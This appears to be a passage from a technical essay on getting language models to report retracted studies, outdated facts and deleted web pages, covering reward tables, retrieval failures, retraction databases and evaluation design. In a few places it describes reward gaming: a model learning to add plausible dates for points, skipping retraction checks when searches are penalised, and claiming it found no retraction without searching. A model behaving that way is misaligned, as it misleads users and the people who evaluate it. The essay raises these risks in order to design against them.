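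The paper also explains why models make confident errors about rare facts after pre-training alone. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Whether a journal has retracted an obscure paper is a similar kind of fact, because the title gives no hint and the notice may appear once in the data or not at all.

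A penalty only discourages answers that the model has some reason to doubt. If the training data contained a hundred favourable articles about a trial and no retraction notice, the model may be 95% confident in the finding and state it under a three-point penalty, or even a ten-point one. Having the model give a date and a named source with the finding protects the user better.

### A reward for answers without search

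Before training, the developer can ask the model several times, in neutral wording, whether each paper has been retracted. The answers show which retractions the model remembers, and the developer can set the reward accordingly. The following version uses a 75% threshold.

| Question about | One point | No points | Three points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding whose retraction the model remembers | Reports the retraction | Abstains | Presents the finding as sound |
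| A finding from one study, with no notice before the cutoff | Gives the finding with its source or a true date | Abstains, or gives the finding with neither | Claims a retraction, or misstates the finding |
| A fact that won't change | Answers correctly | Abstains | Answers incorrectly |

The second row applies both to studies that journals retracted after the cutoff and to studies that are still sound, since the model can't tell them apart. The developer should also deduct a fraction of a point for an unnecessary warning in the third row, so that the model doesn't add warnings to everything.

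Some retractions have been public for years, but the model shows no sign of remembering them. These are best left out of the reward. Rewarding a correct report would encourage guessing, and rewarding a dated answer would train the model to vouch for a retracted paper. They still belong in the final test, because users can get bad answers about these retractions whether or not the developer trained on them.

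### Getting a model to use its newest knowledge

A model may have learned newer information and still give an older answer. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) describes *TAQA*, a set of 20,148 questions about facts that had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but the model's answers best matched the facts of 2019.

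The researchers tried three remedies. In the first, they wrote the target year into the prompt and added five example questions with answers from that year. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no mention of the year. They chose the questions the model had already come closest to answering correctly, so that training would draw out existing knowledge instead of adding new facts.

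The third remedy, adaptive fine-tuning, trains the model to give dated answers. For each question, the researchers looked for the latest year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained it to begin with the words "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year and the answer.

| Llama 2 70B | Match with 2022 answers | Best match with any year's answer |
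|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| With 2022 in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning the model to give 2022 answers raised its score for that year by 62%. When the researchers fine-tuned it on answers from random years instead, it didn't shift towards recent facts, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

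The improved model still gave many old answers, since its score for 2022 is only half its best score for any year. The facts in *TAQA*, such as who holds an office, change when a new answer replaces an old one, but a retraction often leaves only a reason to stop giving the old answer. The method may still help a model trained on both a paper and its retraction notice, but the study doesn't test this.

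Later work shows that the dates need checking too. *TAQA*'s scoring does not depend on whether the stated year is right. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scored eight models on current facts, first on the answer alone and then on both the answer and its date. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, performance fell by an average of 21.7% when the date also had to be right. If a reward gives points for any date, a model can learn to add a plausible one.

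A model can also state one year while writing as if it were another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compares the year a model gives when asked with the year implied by its grammar. The researchers found the implied year by having models continue phrases such as "In 2021 there" and noting the year at which "was" changed to "is" or "will". Putting a new year in the prompt successfully changed the stated year in 94.6% of trials but the implied year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that states the right date will also treat an old finding as old.

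Another approach, used in *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025), is to train a group of smaller models, each on two years of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, the system switches off every model whose text runs past that date, which reduced errors from using later knowledge by up to 15%. This could show the answer a system would have given before a retraction. It is less useful for correcting today's answer, because the models trained on older text stay on and may still push the answer towards the retracted finding.

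### Editing or removing a withdrawn claim

A developer can try to edit a model by changing a small part of its parameters instead of retraining it. The study of the current year also tested such edits. Across eight edited models, edits aimed at the year implied by grammar brought that year to within six years of the target but left the stated year almost unchanged. Edits aimed at the stated year could change it, but did not carry over to the year implied by grammar.

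The same could happen with a retraction. After an edit, a model might correctly say that a journal has retracted a paper when asked directly, but still recommend the paper in a summary. A developer should test both kinds of question, and also ask about sound papers similar to the retracted one, because the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found in fine-tuning may also occur with edits. More precise methods may come from work like *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), which looks for the internal components that respond to particular years, but this is still far from a safe way to correct what a model says about thousands of papers.

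Removing the claim is usually the wrong aim. A model with no memory of Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on the MMR vaccine couldn't explain how the scare began or warn a user who planned to cite the paper. Deleting the paper from the training data also leaves behind the news stories and blogs that repeated its claims.

It makes more sense to add the retraction to the training text, for example by putting "RETRACTED" in the title of every copy of the paper. Thelwall accidentally included three papers with such titles in his set of sound papers. When his three models were given the full text, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine replies, so models can usually use the label when it is in the prompt. A separate test is needed to show whether they would remember it from training.

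### When a warning is worth giving

One objection is that this produces useless hedging. If journals have retracted one in every 500 papers that a model draws on, a warning with every paper would be unnecessary 499 times out of 500, and users would soon stop reading it.

The objection is right about blanket warnings. If the chance of a retraction is *p*, a missed retraction does harm *H* and an unnecessary warning costs the user *C*, then a warning is worthwhile when

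*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At one in 500, the harm has to be more than 499 times as bad as the nuisance. That may be true of a drug dose, but it won't be for most questions.

The calculation changes when the model has a specific reason to doubt a paper. At the average rates of Thelwall's three models, a collection of 100,000 papers with 200 retractions would produce 30 correct flags and 57 false ones. A flagged paper would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of being retracted, compared with 0.2% for any paper in the collection. A warning would be worthwhile if missing a retraction did more than about twice as much harm as a false warning. The chance is probably lower than one in three for ordinary papers, because the retracted papers in the test were famous.

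If the chance that a journal has retracted a paper is only one in three, that is too low for the model to state it as fact. The model can say, "I vaguely remember a retraction, so it's worth checking the journal's page before you cite this." Konradin Metze told Retraction Watch that such replies are useless, but someone could check a list of 87 papers out of 100,000.

Most answers need no warning if they name their evidence. "A 2022 trial of 40 people found that the drug shortened colds" is barely longer than "The drug shortens colds", and it helps the reader judge how much to rely on the claim, even when the trial is sound. The model should add a separate warning when it remembers a retraction or serious criticism, or when an important decision depends on a single study. It shouldn't add one to a medical fact that many independent studies support.

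### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page, contains the instructions that the model receives at the start of some conversations. The November 2026 version gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and tells Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when speaking to someone on the current date.

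For current events, Claude should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If it can't check a claim about something that happened after its training cutoff, it should neither confirm nor deny it. For example, if a user said that a journal had retracted a paper in August 2026, Claude should say that it can't tell from memory whether that is true. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant and keep caveats short.

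These rules are close to the target behaviour, but they leave a difficult judgement to the model. They call for a notice wherever Claude's knowledge "could be superseded", which literally includes nearly every scientific finding. Their example for current events is who holds an office, which plainly changes. A rule about findings that depend on a single study would give the model clearer guidance.

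The prompt also supplies some facts from after the cutoff, including the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026. It states that the notice is Claude's only source for these events and that the situation may have changed since. A developer could do the same for a few retractions of widely used papers, but a complete list would be far too long for a prompt.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), calls for evidence-based answers to factual questions, with emphasis on the positions that have the strongest scientific support. It normally allows the model to tell users its cutoff. The February 2025 version included "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

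The Model Spec also asks for a short disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions, saying that the model is not a professional or suggesting that the user consult one. The disclaimer depends on the subject of the question, whatever the state of the evidence, so a user who is told to see a doctor doesn't learn from it that a journal has retracted the trial behind the answer.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have, including honesty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* says that part of this honesty is being calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence should match how likely it is to be right. A general principle like this matters because the detailed instructions don't reach every user. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompts don't apply to the Claude API, which other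 companies use to build their own products. Those companies have to write their own instructions about the cutoff or rely on what the model learned in training.

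## What to train a model to check when it can search

A model that can search should catch any retraction that one lookup would find, even one issued after its training cutoff. Thelwall concluded that models can barely tell retracted papers from valid ones, but he made an exception for models that are allowed to check online and do so.

A dated answer is no longer enough either. In the cold drug example, a model with search should discover that the journal retracted the trial in June. But a notice from this morning may not be in any database yet, and if a journal deletes a paper without a notice, there is nothing to look up.

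### The check, step by step

The check is worth making when an answer depends on one study or a few. Brian Wansink's retracted soy study shows how it works.

1. Identify the source. If the search finds a news story about soy labels, the model should trace it to Wansink's paper and note the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. Titles are less reliable. When Gracia matched retracted papers to a training collection by title and year, about 3% of the matches were to another publication of the same work.
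2. Query a retraction record with the DOI. The soy study has a retraction from April 2017.
3. Read the notice for the reason. Here it is the overlap with the paper from 2000, which doesn't make the finding false.
4. Look for support from other data. The 2000 paper doesn't count as separate confirmation. Reviews need care too, since only 5% of systematic reviews corrected themselves after a retraction, according to research that Mo and colleagues cite.
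5. Answer, and state the status of the evidence.

If the fourth step finds nothing, a good answer would be: "The most relevant study I found is by Brian Wansink. The journal retracted it in 2017 because it overlapped heavily with his paper from 2000. The finding may be right, but I found no independent study that confirms it."

### What the retraction records contain

The Retraction Watch database is the best place to start. Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs for publishers, bought it in September 2023 and made it free. Each entry lists the paper, the date and type of the notice, and one or more reasons. Oppenlaender counted 111 reason codes. According to Crossref's documentation page *Retraction Watch*, the database is updated every working day. A program can download the whole file or send queries to Crossref.

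No single list of retractions is complete. Information Today Europe's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community* reports that, in 2023, publishers had reported about 14,000 retractions to Crossref and Retraction Watch had 43,000. Together they had about 50,000, so some 7,000 appeared only in the publishers' reports. Crossref's query service now returns retractions from both lists, and Crossref labels each with its source, so a model should not filter out either one.

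The database also covers corrections and expressions of concern less thoroughly than retractions. Some entries have no DOI, so the model should search by title and year if a DOI search fails. Some notices are behind a paywall, so the model may be able to read only the reason codes.

PubMed (the American index of medical research) and the publisher's page are useful second checks. Retraction Watch draws on both, so they aren't fully independent of it, but the publisher's page can show a notice from the last few days. General catalogues are less consistent, as *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) notes, but OpenAlex, a free one, flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in Gracia's October 2026 check. Those retractions were all at least two years old, so the result is weak evidence about recent ones.

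Retractions also come late, after about 34 months on average according to Mo and colleagues, so the model shouldn't present a search that finds no retraction as proof that the paper is sound.

### How a search system loses the notice

A typical search system stores copies of documents, cuts them into passages, selects the passages that best match the question and puts them in the model's prompt. A retraction notice can disappear at any of these stages.

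MSK Library tracked one example, a study of the cancer drug tamoxifen that a journal retracted on 12 May 2025. The publisher's page and PubMed had prominent warnings. SciSpace used an old copy that had no warning, and its search didn't find the separate retraction notice. Consensus linked to the publisher's marked page but showed no warning in its own results. Elicit's text version had the word "RETRACTED" throughout, but its summary left out the retraction.

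A model can also miss a retraction banner at the top of an article if the search system gives it only a passage from the results section. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave models the most relevant 512 tokens of each web page, which could easily exclude a banner. It also included the page's title, so "RETRACTED" in the title would survive. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the first 512 tokens of each document, which would usually preserve a banner but can cut off the evidence. For about one question in seven, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document.

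The warning may also exist only in a database field that never reaches the prompt. As *Dead Science Walking* points out, a system can't discount retracted evidence if its context doesn't include the retraction. The warning may also be missing from pages that cite the paper. Shi and colleagues found no automatic way to pass a retraction warning to every Wikipedia page that cites a retracted paper, and they suggest citation templates that fetch the status from Crossref or Retraction Watch.

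A developer can solve much of this without training the model. The search tool can look up every paper's DOI and attach the status, date and reason to each passage, including passages from stored copies. The larger models that Gracia tested nearly always chose the right version once it had a clear label. The model then needs training mainly for sources the tool can't identify, such as a news story that describes a study without linking to it.

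### When search results disagree

Even when the prompt includes the notice, it may be one document among ten, and the others may repeat the retracted finding. To study how models handle such disagreements, Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Two trained annotators labelled the type of conflict in each set of results, and a third reviewed the labels. Each type of conflict has an expected behaviour for the model.

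| Conflict in the search results | Expected behaviour | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer directly | 161 |
| Different answers that are compatible | Combine them without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Prefer the newer information | 62 |
| Misinformation | Disregard the inaccurate source | 5 |

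With an ordinary prompt, the models followed the expected behaviour 59% to 68% of the time. Telling them the correct type of conflict raised this by an average of 24 points, while asking them to identify the type before answering raised it by 9. The best model identified the type correctly only 65% of the time.

The improvement was uneven. When Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the type first, its score on conflicting opinions rose from 36% to 73%, but its score on questions without a conflict fell from 78% to 75%. These models are now old. Another language model graded the answers, though it agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 100.

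None of the five behaviours quite suits a retraction. If the model treats the paper as outdated, it may prefer a newer blog post that repeats the finding. If it treats the paper as misinformation, it may leave it out, so a user who already knows the paper gets no warning. If it stays neutral, it would give an invented trial the same weight as the criticism of it. Withdrawn evidence needs its own category, in which the model reports the claim, the retraction and the reason for it, and then what the remaining evidence shows.

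Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested newer models on 144 questions about changing facts. They gave the models the documents containing the answer, then added several kinds of misleading ones, keeping the number and length roughly constant.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
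|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a similar question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With false and re-dated pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone did limited damage. The re-dated pages, old texts with a new date, better represent the situation after a retraction, when websites keep republishing the finding. A test that includes only the paper and its retraction notice would therefore be too easy.

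Having the model judge each document before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% when false pages were present and their addresses were visible. The same method lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 34.8% to 19.8%, so a developer should test it on their own model.

Models also relied heavily on source and date labels. Accuracy fell by 23.6 points when Hu and colleagues swapped the site names of true and false documents, and by 7.3 points when they swapped the dates of current and outdated ones. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that recency influenced models more than a stated level of reliability did, so which label matters most seems to depend on the test. Neither label is a good guide to whether a paper has been retracted, because the retracted paper is often on a respected publisher's site and an article repeating it may be newer than the retraction notice.

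Prompt instructions can make a model more likely to abandon correct answers. On Ahmed and colleagues' medical questions, one outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. The figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge. A developer shouldn't give a blanket instruction to trust search results over memory, because a model that has learned of a retraction in training may then disregard it on finding an unmarked copy of the paper. The model should look up the paper's status when its memory and the search results conflict.

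### Deleted and rewritten pages

A model should consult a web archive when a link is dead, when a page has changed since someone cited it, or when the user asks what a page contained on a certain date. For a journal article, it should first check for a retraction, since a copy archived before the notice won't show it. If the owner removed the page to protect someone's privacy, the model should not use the archived copy.

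The citation should give the original publisher and the date of the copy, and make clear that the page is gone. For example, the model could write, "The town's website gave 1911 as the opening year. The page is no longer online, and this comes from a copy archived in March 2019." The missing page isn't evidence against the 1911 date, so the answer needs no further warning.

Archives have gaps, so anyone writing a test should save the pages along with the questions. Ahmed and colleagues' automatic capture worked for only 39 of their 87 official medical pages, and the others blocked it or were unavailable.

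An archived copy can also look more current than it is. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) showed five open models an older and a newer version of each of 595 Wikipedia pages. Each version had its revision date and a collection date, the day it was supposedly fetched. Each question was about a day when the newer version was already in place.

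In one condition, the newer version's collection date matched the day in the question, and the older version's was a day later. When the researchers swapped the two collection dates, accuracy fell by 38 to 51 points, although the texts and revision dates were unchanged. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, fell from 77% to 28%. In a further test on 128 pages, most of the effect remained when the researchers told the models not to choose by collection date.

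The effect was small for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and much smaller for the open models when both collection dates were far from the day in the question. Still, search tools can easily avoid the risk by showing the archived version's date and omitting the fetch date.

The hardest case is an official page that reverses its position. Until November 2025, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that studies had found "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". That page cited decades of research, according to Scientific American. The version that replaced it says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The CDC revised the page again in July 2026 but kept this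 position, according to Funk's *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (2026).

A model that always prefers the newest page, or the official one, would get this wrong. Rewriting a page doesn't change what earlier studies found, so the model should compare the two versions and look for new evidence behind the change. There was none by August 2026, when Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to produce evidence of a link. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine information.

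If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the answer is still no, and the model can add that the CDC changed its page without new evidence of a link. If the user asks for the CDC's current position, the new wording is the correct answer. An answer key needs separate entries for these two questions.

### Rewarding the check without rewarding needless searches

The simplest reward for a search model depends only on its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists this design and others, including one that favours the shortest route to a correct answer. Favouring short routes can teach a model to skip the retraction check, because most papers are sound and the answer is usually right without checking.

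A short calculation shows how easily this happens. With the same points as for answers from memory (one for reporting a retraction, minus three for presenting the finding as sound), a lookup that reveals a retraction is worth four points. If journals have retracted one in 500 of the papers, the average lookup is worth

4 × 1/500 = 0.008 points

A penalty of 0.01 points per search would then make skipping the check the better strategy. If one in five papers in the training questions is retracted, a lookup gains 0.8 points on average, so a small penalty won't discourage checking. The questions must still include sound papers, with a penalty for inventing a retraction, so that the model learns to look instead of guessing.

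*SAAS* (2026) penalises searches on questions that the model can answer from memory, and searches beyond the shortest successful attempt, rather than penalising every search equally. This is sensible for ordinary facts, but it would still penalise most retraction checks, because a check doesn't change the answer when the paper is sound. A developer using this method should leave one status lookup unpenalised for each paper that the answer relies on, and penalise repeated lookups and searches about settled facts.

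*LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a search bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30, but only if the answer itself earns a reward. Requiring a rewarded answer is worth copying because it keeps a model from collecting points by searching and then answering badly. The bonus itself is less suitable here because one successful lookup per paper is enough.

The grader should also read the search log. If the model writes "I found no retraction" without searching for one, it should lose as many points as for a wrong answer, even if the paper is sound.

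### Frozen copies and live search

Live search makes a test hard to repeat. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models twice on its biomedical research questions, five days apart, with settings meant to remove randomness from their output. The two runs agreed on whether a model had failed a question only 78% to 81% of the time. Among questions close to the pass mark, 46.5% switched between pass and fail. The paper attributes this to changes in the live services and erratic tool use, and it withdraws an earlier estimate that 85.8% of its core set of hard questions would remain in that set.

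Reference answers also go out of date during live tests. Hu and colleagues examined the errors in their reference answers and found that 76% occurred because the correct answer had since changed, and another 10% because the source page no longer supported the answer.

A frozen collection of documents removes these changes. Chen and colleagues built one with 100,195 documents for 830 questions, and people verified the evidence for each question. This let them change the search method alone. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search and 70.1% with a search that compares meanings, while making slightly fewer searches. A comparison of models therefore has to use the same search method as well as the same documents.

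Their way of choosing questions would not suit a test of withdrawn sources. They started with 1,266 questions and dropped 137 because the program couldn't download at least one of the pages. A test of deleted pages needs questions whose sources have disappeared, so the evaluator should keep them and supply archived copies.

For retractions, the frozen collection should include an unmarked copy of each retracted paper, the retraction notice, articles that repeat the finding, any independent studies and a copy of the retraction database from the same day. It should also include similar papers that are sound. The evaluator can then tell from the log whether the model never checked, checked but failed to find the notice, or found the notice but didn't use it. To confirm that the model didn't use the notice, the evaluator can rerun the question with only the essential documents, using a method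 from Hu and colleagues. If the model now answers correctly, the other documents caused the error.

Copyright may prevent the evaluator from publishing the collection. *FVA-RAG* (2025) deals with this by publishing each file's size and a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone with a copy of a file can check that it matches the original, but other researchers still have to get the file from its owner.

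A frozen test can't show whether a product receives new notices, so a deployed tool needs a live test as well. The evaluator should run all the tools in the same few days and save every page they retrieve. It also helps to ask daily about papers that journals retracted in the past month and record how many days pass before each tool reports the retraction.
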